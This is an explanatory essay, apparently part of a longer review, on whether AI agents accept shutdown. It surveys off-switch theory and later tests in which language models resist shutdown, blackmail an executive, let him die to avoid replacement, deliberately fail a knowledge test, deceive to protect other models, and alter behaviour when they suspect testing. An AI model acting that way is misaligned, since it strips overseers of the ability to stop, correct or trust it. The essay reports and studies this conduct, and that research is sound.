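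"Safely Interruptible Agents" (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) treats an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour, as if the robot had decided to do something else for a while. The robot then has to learn as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. The paper defines an agent as safely interruptible if interruptions during learning leave no lasting bias in its choices.

Whether a learning agent accepts interruption depends on how it updates its estimates. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates an action's value by assuming that the agent will make the best available choice next. Sarsa uses the choice the agent actually makes next, even if an operator forced it. Suppose an agent can receive a reward of 0.9 per step where nobody interrupts it, or 1 per step on a route where operators often force it to waste a step. A Sarsa agent can learn to accept the lower reward and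 avoid the operators, while a Q-learning agent continues to prefer the route with the higher reward because its estimates leave out the forced steps.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible, and that Sarsa is too if it is changed slightly to update from the choice the agent would have made by itself. They proved a somewhat weaker result for an idealised agent that can learn to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. This result is a counterexample to the idea that a sufficiently intelligent learner must resist interruption.

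The proofs assume the designer has given the agent the right reward, so they don't cover an agent with the wrong goal, which is the main reason people want an off switch. The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa also assume a finite world where the agent can always return to earlier states and keeps trying every option, but a real agent can make mistakes it can't undo. Operators also can't interrupt the agent every time at first, or it might never explore enough to learn its task.

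Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether all learning methods could easily be given this property, and mentioned policy search as an example. Policy search adjusts an agent's behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each choice, and developers now train language models partly with methods of this kind. Orseau and Armstrong also left scheduled shutdowns for later work. An agent that knows it will be switched off at 2 a.m. should put its work in order first without trying to avoid the interruption, and they thought this might require a completely different solution.

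In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues called the red-button headlines misleading, since "installing a kill switch is no technical challenge". They also showed that the guarantee of safe interruptibility can fail when several agents learn together.

In an example from El Mhamdi and colleagues, Adam and Bob ride in two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in front. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car learns to tailgate, so Adam doesn't use his brake even though it still works. Giving each car its own safely interruptible algorithm doesn't help, because Bob's car is learning from Adam's interruptions. The researchers can restore the guarantee of safe interruptibility if the agents can detect interruptions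 and exclude the affected experiences from their learning.

### The off-switch game

Compensation and safe interruptibility are meant to produce an agent that doesn't care about its off switch. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, looked for an agent that would want the switch to work.

In their game, a robot's goal is to do whatever is best for a person, but it is uncertain what that is. It is considering an action whose value to the person is *U*. It can act at once and bypass the off switch, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or defer by proposing the action and waiting. If it defers, the person, who knows *U*, either allows the action or switches the robot off.

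A person who judges correctly allows the action if *U* is positive and stops it if *U* is negative. Deferring is therefore worth the average of whichever is larger, *U* or 0:

value of deferring = E[max(*U*, 0)]

Acting is worth E[*U*], the average value of *U*, and stopping is worth 0. Deferring is worth at least as much as either, so the robot never loses by leaving its switch alone, and it gains if it thinks *U* could be either positive or negative.

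Suppose the robot estimates a 70 per cent chance that the action is worth +10 and a 30 per cent chance that it is worth −20. Acting has an expected value of 7 − 6 = 1, while deferring to the person has an expected value of 7, because the person blocks the action whenever it would do harm.

This works only because the person's decision gives the robot information. If the robot were switched off at random, deferring would never beat the better of the other two options. The robot also has to care about the person's interests, which the game assumes.

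People make mistakes, and the robot may know it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which had better not show the toddler a big red off switch. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the calculation to a person who chooses wrongly with a given probability. If the person is wrong 20 per cent of the time, deferring yields 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 20 = 4.4. The robot still defers, but things change if it becomes 99 per cent sure that the action is worth +10:

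| Chance that the action is good | Person's error rate | Act | Stop | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0% | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| 70% | 20% | 1 | 0 | 4.4 |
| 99% | 0% | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 20% | 9.7 | 0 | 7.88 |

In the last row, the robot does better by bypassing its switch. It stops deferring to this person once it is more than about 89 per cent sure that it is right. When it is 99 per cent sure, it defers only to someone who is wrong less than about 2 per cent of the time.

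Those figures depend on how people make mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) objects to modelling an irrational person as somebody who picks the worst outcome, as Wängberg and colleagues in effect do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. Someone who is wrong 20 per cent of the time about small matters may be wrong much less often about a disaster, which would give the robot more reason to defer.

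The size of the possible loss matters too. If the remaining 1 per cent were the chance of losing 1,000 instead of 20, acting would yield −0.1 on average and deferring would yield 5.92, even if the person errs a fifth of the time. This supports Thorstad's argument that an emergency request should make an agent reconsider, unless the agent has wrongly ruled out the catastrophe.

Designers can't solve this by making the robot doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants defers more readily but produces less value, especially when it has more actions to choose from. They concluded that such a robot is ineffective, although an overconfident one is hard to correct.

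### When the robot has nothing left to ask

The robot that was 70 per cent sure could be 99 per cent sure a month later, after reading people's messages, watching what they bought and studying how they reacted to earlier proposals. The robot defers because it can learn something from the person's decision, so it loses that reason once it has learned all it can by other means. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model makes the person's decision the only source of information. If other sources were available, a robot might disable its switch, gather the information it needed and then decide.

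That might be acceptable if the robot always ended up with the truth, but it can only learn possibilities that its design allows for. Soares and colleagues had raised this objection before the off-switch game existed. They imagined an agent told to maximise people's internal satisfaction, whose programmers expected that they could express dissatisfaction if it did anything alarming. The agent investigates whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and resists anyone who tries to switch it off to stop the drugging. It is uncertain which drug to use, but it does not doubt the assumption that its programmers got wrong. Carey and Everitt likewise list an inaccurate starting belief among the reasons such an agent may ignore instructions.

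Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) adds two objections. First, an AI might not value learning. The proof in the off-switch game closely parallels a theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average, and that theorem assumes an agent that simply maximises expected value. Some philosophers think that an especially risk-averse agent can rationally refuse it. Second, even an AI that values learning might not learn people's actual preferences. These objections remove the guarantee that an AI will accept being switched off, but they don't show how likely a real system is to resist.

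Deference can also break down without any mistake, if the robot knows things that the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), from Russell's research centre at Berkeley, proves that even an AI helping a perfectly rational person will sometimes do best by avoiding shutdown. An invented case shows how. A robot maintains a company's servers and wants to install an update. Only the robot can tell whether the update is urgent, and only the manager knows whether an important customer is online:

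| | Customer offline | Customer online |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent update | +13 | +5 |
| Routine update | +1 | −7 |

If all four cases are equally likely and the robot always asks, the manager should agree when the customer is offline and refuse when the customer is online. The average outcome is then worth 3.5, because the manager also refuses urgent updates worth 5. If the robot instead bypasses the off switch by installing urgent updates without asking, and asks only about routine ones, the manager's average rises to 4.75.

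The natural remedy is to let the AI explain itself to its operator. More communication never lowers what the two can expect to achieve together, but a limited channel, such as a one-line summary of a long task, can make the AI defer less.

Carey and Everitt approach the problem from the other end and ask what behaviour would be enough to protect people. They prove that an agent will do no harm on average if it meets three conditions:

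- It shuts down properly, along with any helpers it has created, whenever somebody asks.
- It ensures that the person is vigilant, meaning that the person asks for a shutdown whenever the available information suggests that continuing would be worse.
- People can stop it at any time without making themselves worse off.

The last condition closes a loophole. An agent could obey every order but make itself so indispensable that no one would order it to stop, because stopping it would do more harm than letting it run. In the terms of the unplug argument, NON-INTERFERENCE would seem to hold, but WILL would fail.

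The conditions still allow some manipulation. An agent might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant person would let it continue because the overall result was good. The conditions also require constant supervision, which Carey and Everitt accept may be impractical. A supervisor might have to monitor an agent that acts every few seconds for days.

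### Ignoring how long it will run

Thornley's design doesn't depend on people judging well. The earlier theorems about tampering don't apply to it, because it drops the assumption that an agent can rank every pair of outcomes. The agent prefers one possible run to another only if both last equally long. For example, an agent built to find facts prefers whichever of two equally long runs has more discoveries, but has no preference between a short run and a long one, however many more discoveries the long one contains.

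In the worked example, blocking the button uses up 1 point of effort, which is wasted whether the agent is switched off early or runs to the end. Blocking only makes a long run more likely, and the agent has no preference for a long run, so it leaves the button alone, however wise or well informed the person at the button is.

Thorstad describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained agents to behave this way. They used gridworlds, simple games in which an agent moves around a grid one square at a time and collects coins. The agent could make the game last longer by moving onto a button. The training reduced the reward for game lengths the agent had already chosen often, which encouraged it to vary its choice.

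The researchers measured the agents' neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is highest when an agent is equally likely to choose each available game length. Usefulness compares the coins an agent collects with the most it could have collected in a game of that length. The trained agents came close to the best possible score on both, which shows that the two goals are compatible in a small world where steps and coins are easy to count. The result is much weaker evidence about an agent that runs a company's computers, because its possible lifespans and the value of its work are hard to define.

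Thorstad objects that the design carries a high safety tax, meaning that the agent gives up a lot of performance to be safe. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short game and 10 in a long one. An ordinary agent extends the game and collects 10. The neutral agent chooses each length half the time and averages 5.5, yet gets a perfect score for Usefulness because it collects everything available in whichever game it plays. If the long game contains 100 coins, the neutral agent averages 50.5, and its loss keeps growing without limit as coins are added to the long game. Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues know their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

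Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that they shouldn't pay their taxes because they would be richer for it whether or not they go to jail. That person ignores that not paying makes jail more likely, just as the agent ignores how its choices affect how long it will run.

But the design is meant to produce this blind spot. An agent that considers how its choices affect its lifespan has a reason to guard its switch, so some loss is unavoidable. The size of the loss depends on who controls how long the agent runs. Neutrality loses most when the agent does, as in the gridworld. In ordinary use, people decide how long an agent runs, and they can leave a useful one on. A later version of the proposal also drops the random choice between lengths. Instead, the agent treats the probability of each length as fixed and does whatever is best on average across them. It might still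 neglect to recharge its battery, so somebody would have to do that.

Thorstad argues more broadly that developers should find out how likely shutdown resistance is, and what causes it, before they make large sacrifices to prevent it. That is reasonable, since a sacrifice that is justified for a system that could cause a catastrophe may be far too large for a program that sorts email. The same reasoning applies to the off-switch game, where extra uncertainty makes the robot less productive. A company that competes with less careful rivals will be reluctant to make either sacrifice.

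### Giving the stop command absolute priority

A valuable enough task can outweigh an ordinary aversion to tampering. Giving the stop command absolute priority would prevent this. The agent would rank its options by obedience first and consider its task only to break ties, just as a dictionary lists every word beginning with A before any word beginning with B, whatever letters follow.

An agent can only be more or less likely to obey. If any increase in that likelihood takes priority over the task, the agent should keep looking for tiny increases and never start work. Soares and colleagues foresaw this problem, warning that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour "at all costs" might use up valuable resources "verifying and reverifying that it could shut down if asked".

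Designers could apply the priority on obeying shutdown orders only after an order arrives. The agent would then get on with its work, but the priority wouldn't stop it from preventing the order, perhaps by hiding bad news. Designers could instead have the agent ignore differences of less than one in a million in its chance of obeying, but it could then weaken its off switch in very small steps.

An agent that puts stopping above everything also needs a way to check whether a stop order comes from someone entitled to give it. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven current models by planting a fake order to halt in the files and database results they read while working, 32 times for each model. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped 26 times and Grok 4.6 stopped 15 times. Fable 5 stopped once and Qwen 3.8 27B never did, but without a way to check where an order came from, those two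 also ignored genuine orders on the same set of tasks much more often than Gemini or Grok did.

Biyani and colleagues' remedy is a tool that lets the model check an order's digital signature. It would have stopped the stranger in Perez's account who changed his display name. It works only if the operators keep the signing key safe, which OpenAI failed to do with a different key in July 2026.

### An AI whose main goal is to be shut down

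Developers could also give an agent a reason to reach its off switch. In the 2026 paper *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer proposes an AI whose primary goal is to shut down and whose secondary goal is the work people want from it. The AI does that work if it is too weak to reach its off switch, but switches itself off if it is strong enough, much as a safety valve opens when the pressure gets too high.

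Conitzer puts the AI inside two nested sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments. The inner one is deliberately weak, and the off switch lies just outside it. The outer one is as strong as possible. Any ability that would worry people should give the AI a quick way out of the inner sandbox. For instance, developers could set up a public website that shuts the AI down as soon as anyone visits it, and tell the AI about it. An AI that gained unrestricted access to the web could achieve its main goal of being shut down with a single visit. Puzzles about what other people are thinking could do the same for manipulation, if they were easier to solve than a real person is to manipulate.

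*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) had already proposed using such an AI as a tripwire for dangerous abilities. The paper also argues that a problem raised by Soares and colleagues, that the AI would manipulate people into shutting it down, is not so serious. Conitzer's nearby switch partly addresses this problem, since an AI with an easy way to stop has little need to provoke people into shutting it down.

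The proposal has an advantage over the other designs because it could also help developers notice dangerous abilities. Developers often don't know which abilities a new system has, and a system that wants to stay on may hide them. A system built this way would reveal a dangerous ability by using it to switch itself off.

Conitzer sketches a proof that people who used this method would never create a dangerous AI. It needs four assumptions about every dangerous level of ability:

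- Some lower level is already enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- People will test an AI between those two levels before they try anything stronger.
- That AI will immediately escape and press the button.
- People will then stop building stronger AI.

Conitzer calls these assumptions "rather strong" and doubts each of them. Developers may fail to foresee a dangerous ability and so leave no exit for it. Abilities may also increase so much from one model to the next that nobody tests an AI at the levels in between.

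An AI designed to seek shutdown may not pursue it in the way people meant. It might blow up the world to make sure it stayed off, or first build other AIs to stop anyone restarting it. A language model trained earlier to complete every objective might delay the shutdown until it had finished its secondary task, perhaps changing a great deal in the meantime. Conitzer also worries that the AI might waste its time looking for a way to shut down, though good design could make it give up after a short search.

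Even a well-behaved AI might solve the puzzle and switch itself off after years of work, when people had come to depend on it. Conitzer therefore prefers puzzles that an AI either solves at once or never solves.

The last assumption is about people, and the design does nothing to ensure that it holds. When the valve opens, the company loses a product but sees no harm, which makes it tempting to treat the shutdown as a fault. The company could make the inner sandbox slightly harder to escape, restart the AI, and repeat this after each shutdown until it was running an AI that could also escape the outer sandbox.

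## Whether current models resist shutdown in tests

Since late 2024, researchers have tested how language models behave when told they are about to be shut down. Some models keep working, and a few interfere with the shutdown mechanism. Only interference contradicts the assumption that a model will not obstruct its own shutdown, because people can still switch off a model that ignores a request to stop.

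### Interrupted at work

The best-known of these experiments comes from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI agents. In a study published in 2026, Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. The models had to run a command to get each new problem, and partway through, a message warned them that running it again would shut them down. Thorstad reports that the researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

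Thorstad finds this unsurprising, because the models had been told to complete a task and had no reason to think that a shutdown would do more than interrupt it. When the researchers told the models to comply with a shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time when told to comply even if that interfered with its task. Its rate fell to 2 per cent only when the researchers told it that shutdown took priority "over literally any other instruction".

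Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, suspected that the test's instructions explained the apparent resistance. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, posted in July 2025, they ran their own version of the test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000 times under each of five conditions. They counted only immediate obedience as a success, so a run failed if the model paused to save its answers.

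| What Gemini 2.5 Pro learned about the shutdown | Obeyed at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after a wipe | 100% |
| The shutdown comes only after it has handed in its answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also obeyed every time under the last three conditions, in 500 runs each. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the models had received two conflicting orders and couldn't identify which mattered more. They saw this confusion as a risk of accidents but little evidence that the models had an agenda of their own.

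Palisade's position is closer to this than the exchange suggests. Jeffrey Ladish, its executive director and one of Schlatter's co-authors, attributes the behaviour to a strong drive to complete tasks, not a survival drive, according to *All Compute Is Food*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The two sides still disagree about how effective clearer instructions are. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their own test and found it less effective than theirs, which also spelled out what the model had to do to comply. They didn't test Grok 4, the model that had been hardest to get to comply.

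The right wording can apparently produce full compliance, but two teams of specialists chose different wordings and got different results. Most people who set up an agent will not be thinking about shutdown. Even full compliance in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent.

A maths quiz with a sudden shutdown warning is also an odd situation. ShutdownMod, published by Biyani and colleagues in October 2026, tests models in the middle of ordinary programming work. The researchers cut off a record of an agent's work, insert a request to stop, and see what the model does next. They used 50 tasks from each of two standard benchmarks and 50 recorded sessions with real developers. With six kinds of request, ten cut-off points and seven models, they ran 63,000 tests. In every test, the model could check the request's digital signature.

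Models ignored or refused 0.8 per cent of the requests on one benchmark, 3.6 per cent on the other, called Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4 per cent in the developers' sessions. The researchers had also run a smaller set of benchmark tests without any way to check the signature. These are the percentages of requests that each model failed to obey on Terminal-Bench 2:

| Model | With signature check | Without |
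|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7 | 47.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9 | 29.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1 | 4.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3 | 3.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0 | 23.0 |

Fable 5 went from ignoring almost a quarter of the requests to ignoring none, which suggests that it had ignored them mostly because it doubted where they came from. An operator would want that doubt, because a planted order easily stopped some of the other models.

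Doubt doesn't explain all the failures, since about 61 per cent of those in the developers' sessions came after the model had checked the signature and learned that it was genuine. Kimi K3 verified one scheduled shutdown and then asked to postpone it because its finished work was "unsubmitted". When warned that the budget was nearly spent and ordered to stop at once, it wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

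These rates are low for the best models, but they measure whether a model obeys a shutdown request, not whether it would interfere with a shutdown. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown would get a perfect score. Conversely, an agent that ignores a request scores badly even if it would do nothing to stop its operator from ending the process.

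### Facing replacement

Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* gave sixteen models from several developers a reason to act against the people about to remove them. Each model played an email agent at a fictional company and learned from the company's emails that an executive planned to replace it that day and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96 of 100 runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta each did so in 80, and Llama 4 Maverick did so in none.

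In those runs, the model also had instructions to serve American interests, a goal the company was abandoning. Anthropic then removed the goal and described the replacement as sharing the model's priorities. Opus 4 still blackmailed the executive in 86 per cent of runs, but GPT-4.1's rate fell from 80 per cent to about zero, and Claude Sonnet 3.7's from 65 per cent to 1. When there was neither a threat nor a conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone.

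Anthropic acknowledges that the setting was highly artificial. The researchers repeatedly revised the prompts to make two of their own models more likely to misbehave. They also ruled out alternatives, for instance by implying that the rest of the board could not be reached and that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind. Because the affair and the shutdown appeared so close together in a short set of emails, a model might treat the affair as a plot device it was meant to use.

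In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, the blogger Zvi quotes Wyatt Walls on a test suggesting that the model's self-preservation depended on a single line in its instructions. But Walls adds that many real prompts will be badly written too.

Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real use. But plain instructions helped much less here than they had in the maths test. When the researchers told Opus 4 not to use people's personal affairs as leverage, its blackmail rate fell from 96 to 37 per cent.

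All of those models are now old. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models, including several from that autumn. In a typical scenario, a person brings an agent a problem, and the agent discovers that solving it will get the agent shut down, replaced, restricted or retrained. The person then leaves the decision to the agent. For example, an agent in a hospital pharmacy has to report that its own dose checks are faulty.

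In 26 per cent of 6,944 runs, the agents at least hesitated or objected in a way that favoured their own continuation, and in 70 per cent of those cases the necessary step never happened. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate, at 64 per cent. Three of the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest rates, with Gemini 4 Argon at 4 per cent. When Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol resisted, they argued or stalled, and never acted covertly or blocked the outcome directly.

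Claude Haiku 5.5's rate of 61 per cent looks almost as bad as Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but the model handed the decision back to the person in 43 per cent of its cases. Zhang and colleagues count that as delay because the person had delegated the decision, but they accept that it can be reasonable, and many people would prefer an agent that asked.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's result in SurvAIval is more interesting because the model disobeyed at most about 1 per cent of verified stop requests in ShutdownMod. The main difference is probably that the model receives an order to stop in ShutdownMod but decides for itself in SurvAIval. A model can therefore be reliable when people tell it to stop and unreliable when they ask it to judge whether it should. The unplug argument depends mainly on whether models obey orders to stop, as long as people keep the decision for themselves.

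In a 2026 working paper, researchers at two University of California campuses gave seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, a task that would cause another model to be shut down. According to Fortune, all seven acted to protect the other model, through deception and other means. The researchers suggested that the models might be imitating human loyalty or might be generally averse to harming other agents.

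In SurvAIval, agents broke the rules to save an ordinary software tool from a cost cut in 64 per cent of runs, against 51 per cent when the cut threatened the agent itself. The gap could be due to chance, but agents that break rules for a tool may be protecting whatever seems useful, without any loyalty to other models.

### Survival, the task or confusion

Researchers explain these results in three ways. A model might resist because it is disposed to preserve itself, because it is disposed to finish its task, or because it has misunderstood what people want. The explanations make different predictions about what happens when somebody changes the test:

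| Change to the test | If survival | If the task | If confusion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for shutdown only after the work is done | Resistance stays | It goes | It goes | It went in all three models tested |
| Make shutdown the clear priority, but threaten deletion | Stays | May stay | Goes | It went in the same three models |
| Threaten replacement without assigning a goal | Stays | Goes | Unclear | It stayed in Claude Opus 4 and went in GPT-4.1 |
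| Let the model confirm that the order is genuine | Stays | Stays | Goes | It fell in most models, but not to zero |
| Restrict the agent instead of deleting it | Falls | No change | No change | It fell by half when measured by blocked outcomes |

No single explanation fits all the results. The maths experiments provide almost no evidence of a survival drive, and both teams agree on this. Confusion explains much of what GPT-5, o3 and Gemini did, but it is a poor explanation for an agent that checks a shutdown order, finds it genuine and continues because its work is unfinished.

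The clearest evidence that survival plays some part comes from SurvAIval. In one pair of scenarios, an agent took a short knowledge test. It gave wrong answers on purpose in 5 per cent of runs when nothing depended on the score, and in 24 per cent when a high score would lead to its replacement and deletion. Unclear instructions or unfinished work are unlikely to explain that difference.

Zhang and colleagues also found that different changes reduced different kinds of resistance. When agents faced restriction instead of permanent deletion, resistance in which they cited their own fate fell from 10 to 3 per cent of all runs, while resistance in which they cited the task stayed at 12 per cent. When someone else could reliably cover the work, the pattern reversed, and resistance in which they cited the task roughly halved.

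An agent's stated reason for resisting may not be its real one. In 35 of 79 runs in which the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b resisted, its private reasoning was mainly about its own survival. That reason appeared in its messages to the person in only 17 of those 35 runs. But agents' stated reasons changed with the circumstances, which is some evidence that they were not arbitrary.

Resistance to shutdown sometimes protects other people. A coding agent asked to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10 per cent of runs, but in 54 per cent when the memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Telling the person about the notes would have been enough, so the agent's resistance was still a failure, although a user might be glad of the delay.

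A commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that an agent's motive for resisting shutdown matters less than the post implied. The commenter wrote that an agent that keeps running to finish its work is already following the logic of instrumental convergence, and that clear instructions fix only one instance of it. One of the investigators replied that a model that resists for the sake of a task it was just given is a much easier problem than one with a lasting goal of its own, because people can add a rule that outranks the task.

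Both sides are partly right. If models resist shutdown only to finish a task, developers have a remedy they can test, which they would not have against a hidden goal. But somebody has to foresee the conflict and write the rule, and Grok 4 needed a very emphatic one. An agent that resists only to finish a harmless task can also do real damage if the task itself has gone wrong.

### Whether the models knew it was a test

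A model might obey because it infers that researchers may be watching, or resist because it interprets resistance as the point of the exercise. Google DeepMind found signs of the second in Gemini. In 33 per cent of the runs where Gemini failed to obey at once, its reasoning mentioned that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. The share was 89 per cent among failures that followed an advance warning to comply.

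Anthropic's results suggest the opposite. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether it was in a test or a real deployment. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of the runs where it said it was being tested. Anthropic says nobody can be sure that these statements reflected what drove the model's behaviour, but if they did, the tests may underestimate how often it would misbehave in real deployments.

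This problem has grown with newer models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29 per cent of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. Scenarios about shutdown resistance were among those where it did this most often.

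A shutdown test can still be useful when the model suspects it is being tested. In SurvAIval, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 wrote in their reasoning that almost every scenario was probably a test, but still resisted in 29 and 48 per cent of runs respectively. ShutdownMod's recorded developer sessions are harder to recognise as tests. Two other models, acting as judges, rated these sessions and transcripts of genuine use about equally likely to be tests.

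Researchers use models' written reasoning to investigate their motives, but that reasoning may be getting less informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information there. It also respected security boundaries better than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI later cautioned that an absence of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings.

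### From a maths quiz to a catastrophe

Thorstad accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, and that some future ones probably will unless developers intervene. But he denies that either this or the theorems show much about catastrophic cases. He offers four cautions, all about Schlatter's experiment.

He points out that the models had nothing harmful to do, since solving a few more maths problems hurts nobody. Anthropic's most extreme scenario partly addresses this. An executive who was about to replace the model was trapped in a life-threatening emergency, and the model could keep help from reaching him. Of the ten models in the final results, seven let him die in more than half of the runs, although Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did. Anthropic calls the scenario extremely contrived, and the death of one fictional man is very far from a catastrophe. But the result counts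 against the hope that models will reliably back down once the harm is serious enough.

Thorstad also warns against drawing broad conclusions from a single study of a single task. Several studies now exist, and they strengthen his warning, because Gemini 3.1 Pro appears obedient in one and resistant in another. The warning applies equally to good results, since a low rate of shutdown resistance in programming tasks is weak evidence about how an agent would behave when running a laboratory or a company.

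His third caution is that most of the resistance came from one of the thirteen models, Grok 4, which other researchers already considered unusually risky. That is fair for the runs in which models were told to comply, and Grok 4.6 has since disobeyed almost no verified requests in ShutdownMod. Qwen 3.8, an open-weight model that anyone can run without a signature check, performed worst there.

Finally, he cites Google DeepMind's finding that clearer instructions removed the behaviour, and recommends making shutdown requests clear and explaining the reasons for them. This advice is sensible and easy to follow. Anthropic's blackmail results suggest that it won't be enough in every case, though in that study Anthropic forbade the blackmail and did not tell the model to accept its replacement.

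Thorstad's main conclusion still holds, since no experiment has shown a model resisting shutdown in order to continue with something catastrophic. But the unplug argument needs evidence that a dangerous system *would* comply. The best such evidence is that GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 almost always obeyed orders they could verify, but it covers only programming tasks and goals that people had given the models. Biyani and colleagues note that a model pursuing a misaligned goal it had acquired in training might resist more.

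### What the headlines said

Press reports generally described real findings but left out the test conditions. In late 2024, Futurism introduced a story about OpenAI's o1 with the line "It pursued survival at all costs". In Apollo Research's tests, o1 tried to deactivate an oversight mechanism in 5 per cent of the runs where it had evidence that pursuing its goal would get it shut down. It left the mechanism in place in the other 95 per cent, so it wasn't pursuing survival at all costs, although 5 per cent would be far too high for a system with real power.

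Quartz began its report on the Claude Opus 4 blackmail test by quoting HAL from *2001*. The comparison fits the most striking part of the experiment, in which a model learned it would be removed and acted against the person responsible. But it omits that the testers designed the scenario to make blackmail the only promising option. HAL's first line in the quotation, "This mission is too important for me to allow you to jeopardize it," also fits the explanation that models resist shutdown to finish a task better than the explanation that they do so to survive.

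A University of California study tested whether a model would carry out a task that led to another model's shutdown. Fortune's headline reasonably summarized the result by saying that chatbots would defy orders if asked to delete another model, but it began with "The AI kill switch just got harder to find", which the researchers didn't test. A person with access to the computers could switch off both models. The finding is more worrying for companies that let AI agents supervise other agents, because a supervisor that protects the system it is watching may never tell anyone that the system needs to be switched off.

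## What legislators were told, and the shutdown rules they wrote

Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on technology, opened a July 2023 hearing on AI by imagining a machine that people could not turn off. He wanted the government to invest in research on countermeasures. The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), records that one of his examples was a device "programmed to resist any turning off". The word "programmed" suggests that, like LeCun, he expected machines to resist only if somebody had built them to. He still asked later in the hearing whether the law should require an off switch.

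### A switch that somebody has to press

Stuart Russell, one of the three witnesses, asked for a kill switch that "must be activated" if a system broke into other computers or copied itself. He had written in 2019 that a superintelligent machine would already have taken steps to protect itself, but the two views are consistent if people press the switch early. A system that copies itself or breaks into other computers is showing the abilities it would need to escape, perhaps while people can still stop it.

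Russell's one-sentence proposal includes both a trigger and an obligation to act. It mainly strengthens WILL, because a company would no longer be free to weigh the danger against the inconvenience. It does less for NOTICING. OpenAI's agents met his first condition in July 2026 when they got into Hugging Face's systems, but OpenAI could not have obeyed the rule during the 11 days when it didn't know about the intrusion. The June 27 alert is a harder case, because staff saw agents using an internal service as a route into the company's network, and lawyers could argue at length about whether that counts as breaking into another computer.

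Russell also wanted the law to force companies to recall systems that broke the rules, whether by defaming a real person or by helping terrorists build biological weapons. The company would have to show that the system would never do it again. Russell anticipated the complaint that this was too hard and rejected it as "no excuse." He expected the rule to direct money towards safety research, since a company that couldn't explain its own system might go out of business. Nobody can currently show that a large language model will never defame anyone, so the rule might take every one off the market.

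Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supported a recall mechanism for a different reason. Blumenthal had asked about requiring the ability to terminate an AI system, which Microsoft called "safety brakes". Amodei preferred to catch dangers in tests before release. But he said the science of testing was young, so a model would pass its tests and then turn out to be unsafe at least once, and perhaps repeatedly. People would then need a way to recall or modify it.

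This is a better argument for an off switch than Trump's "little gear", because it starts from the expectation that something will go wrong. Three years later, Amodei's company had to withdraw a model after the government decided the model's safeguards had failed.

Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, said he had found that many consumers did nothing when a company recalled a product. A company that hosts its model avoids this problem because it can cut off every customer at once. The problem is much worse for an open-weight model, because the company can't disable copies that people have already downloaded.

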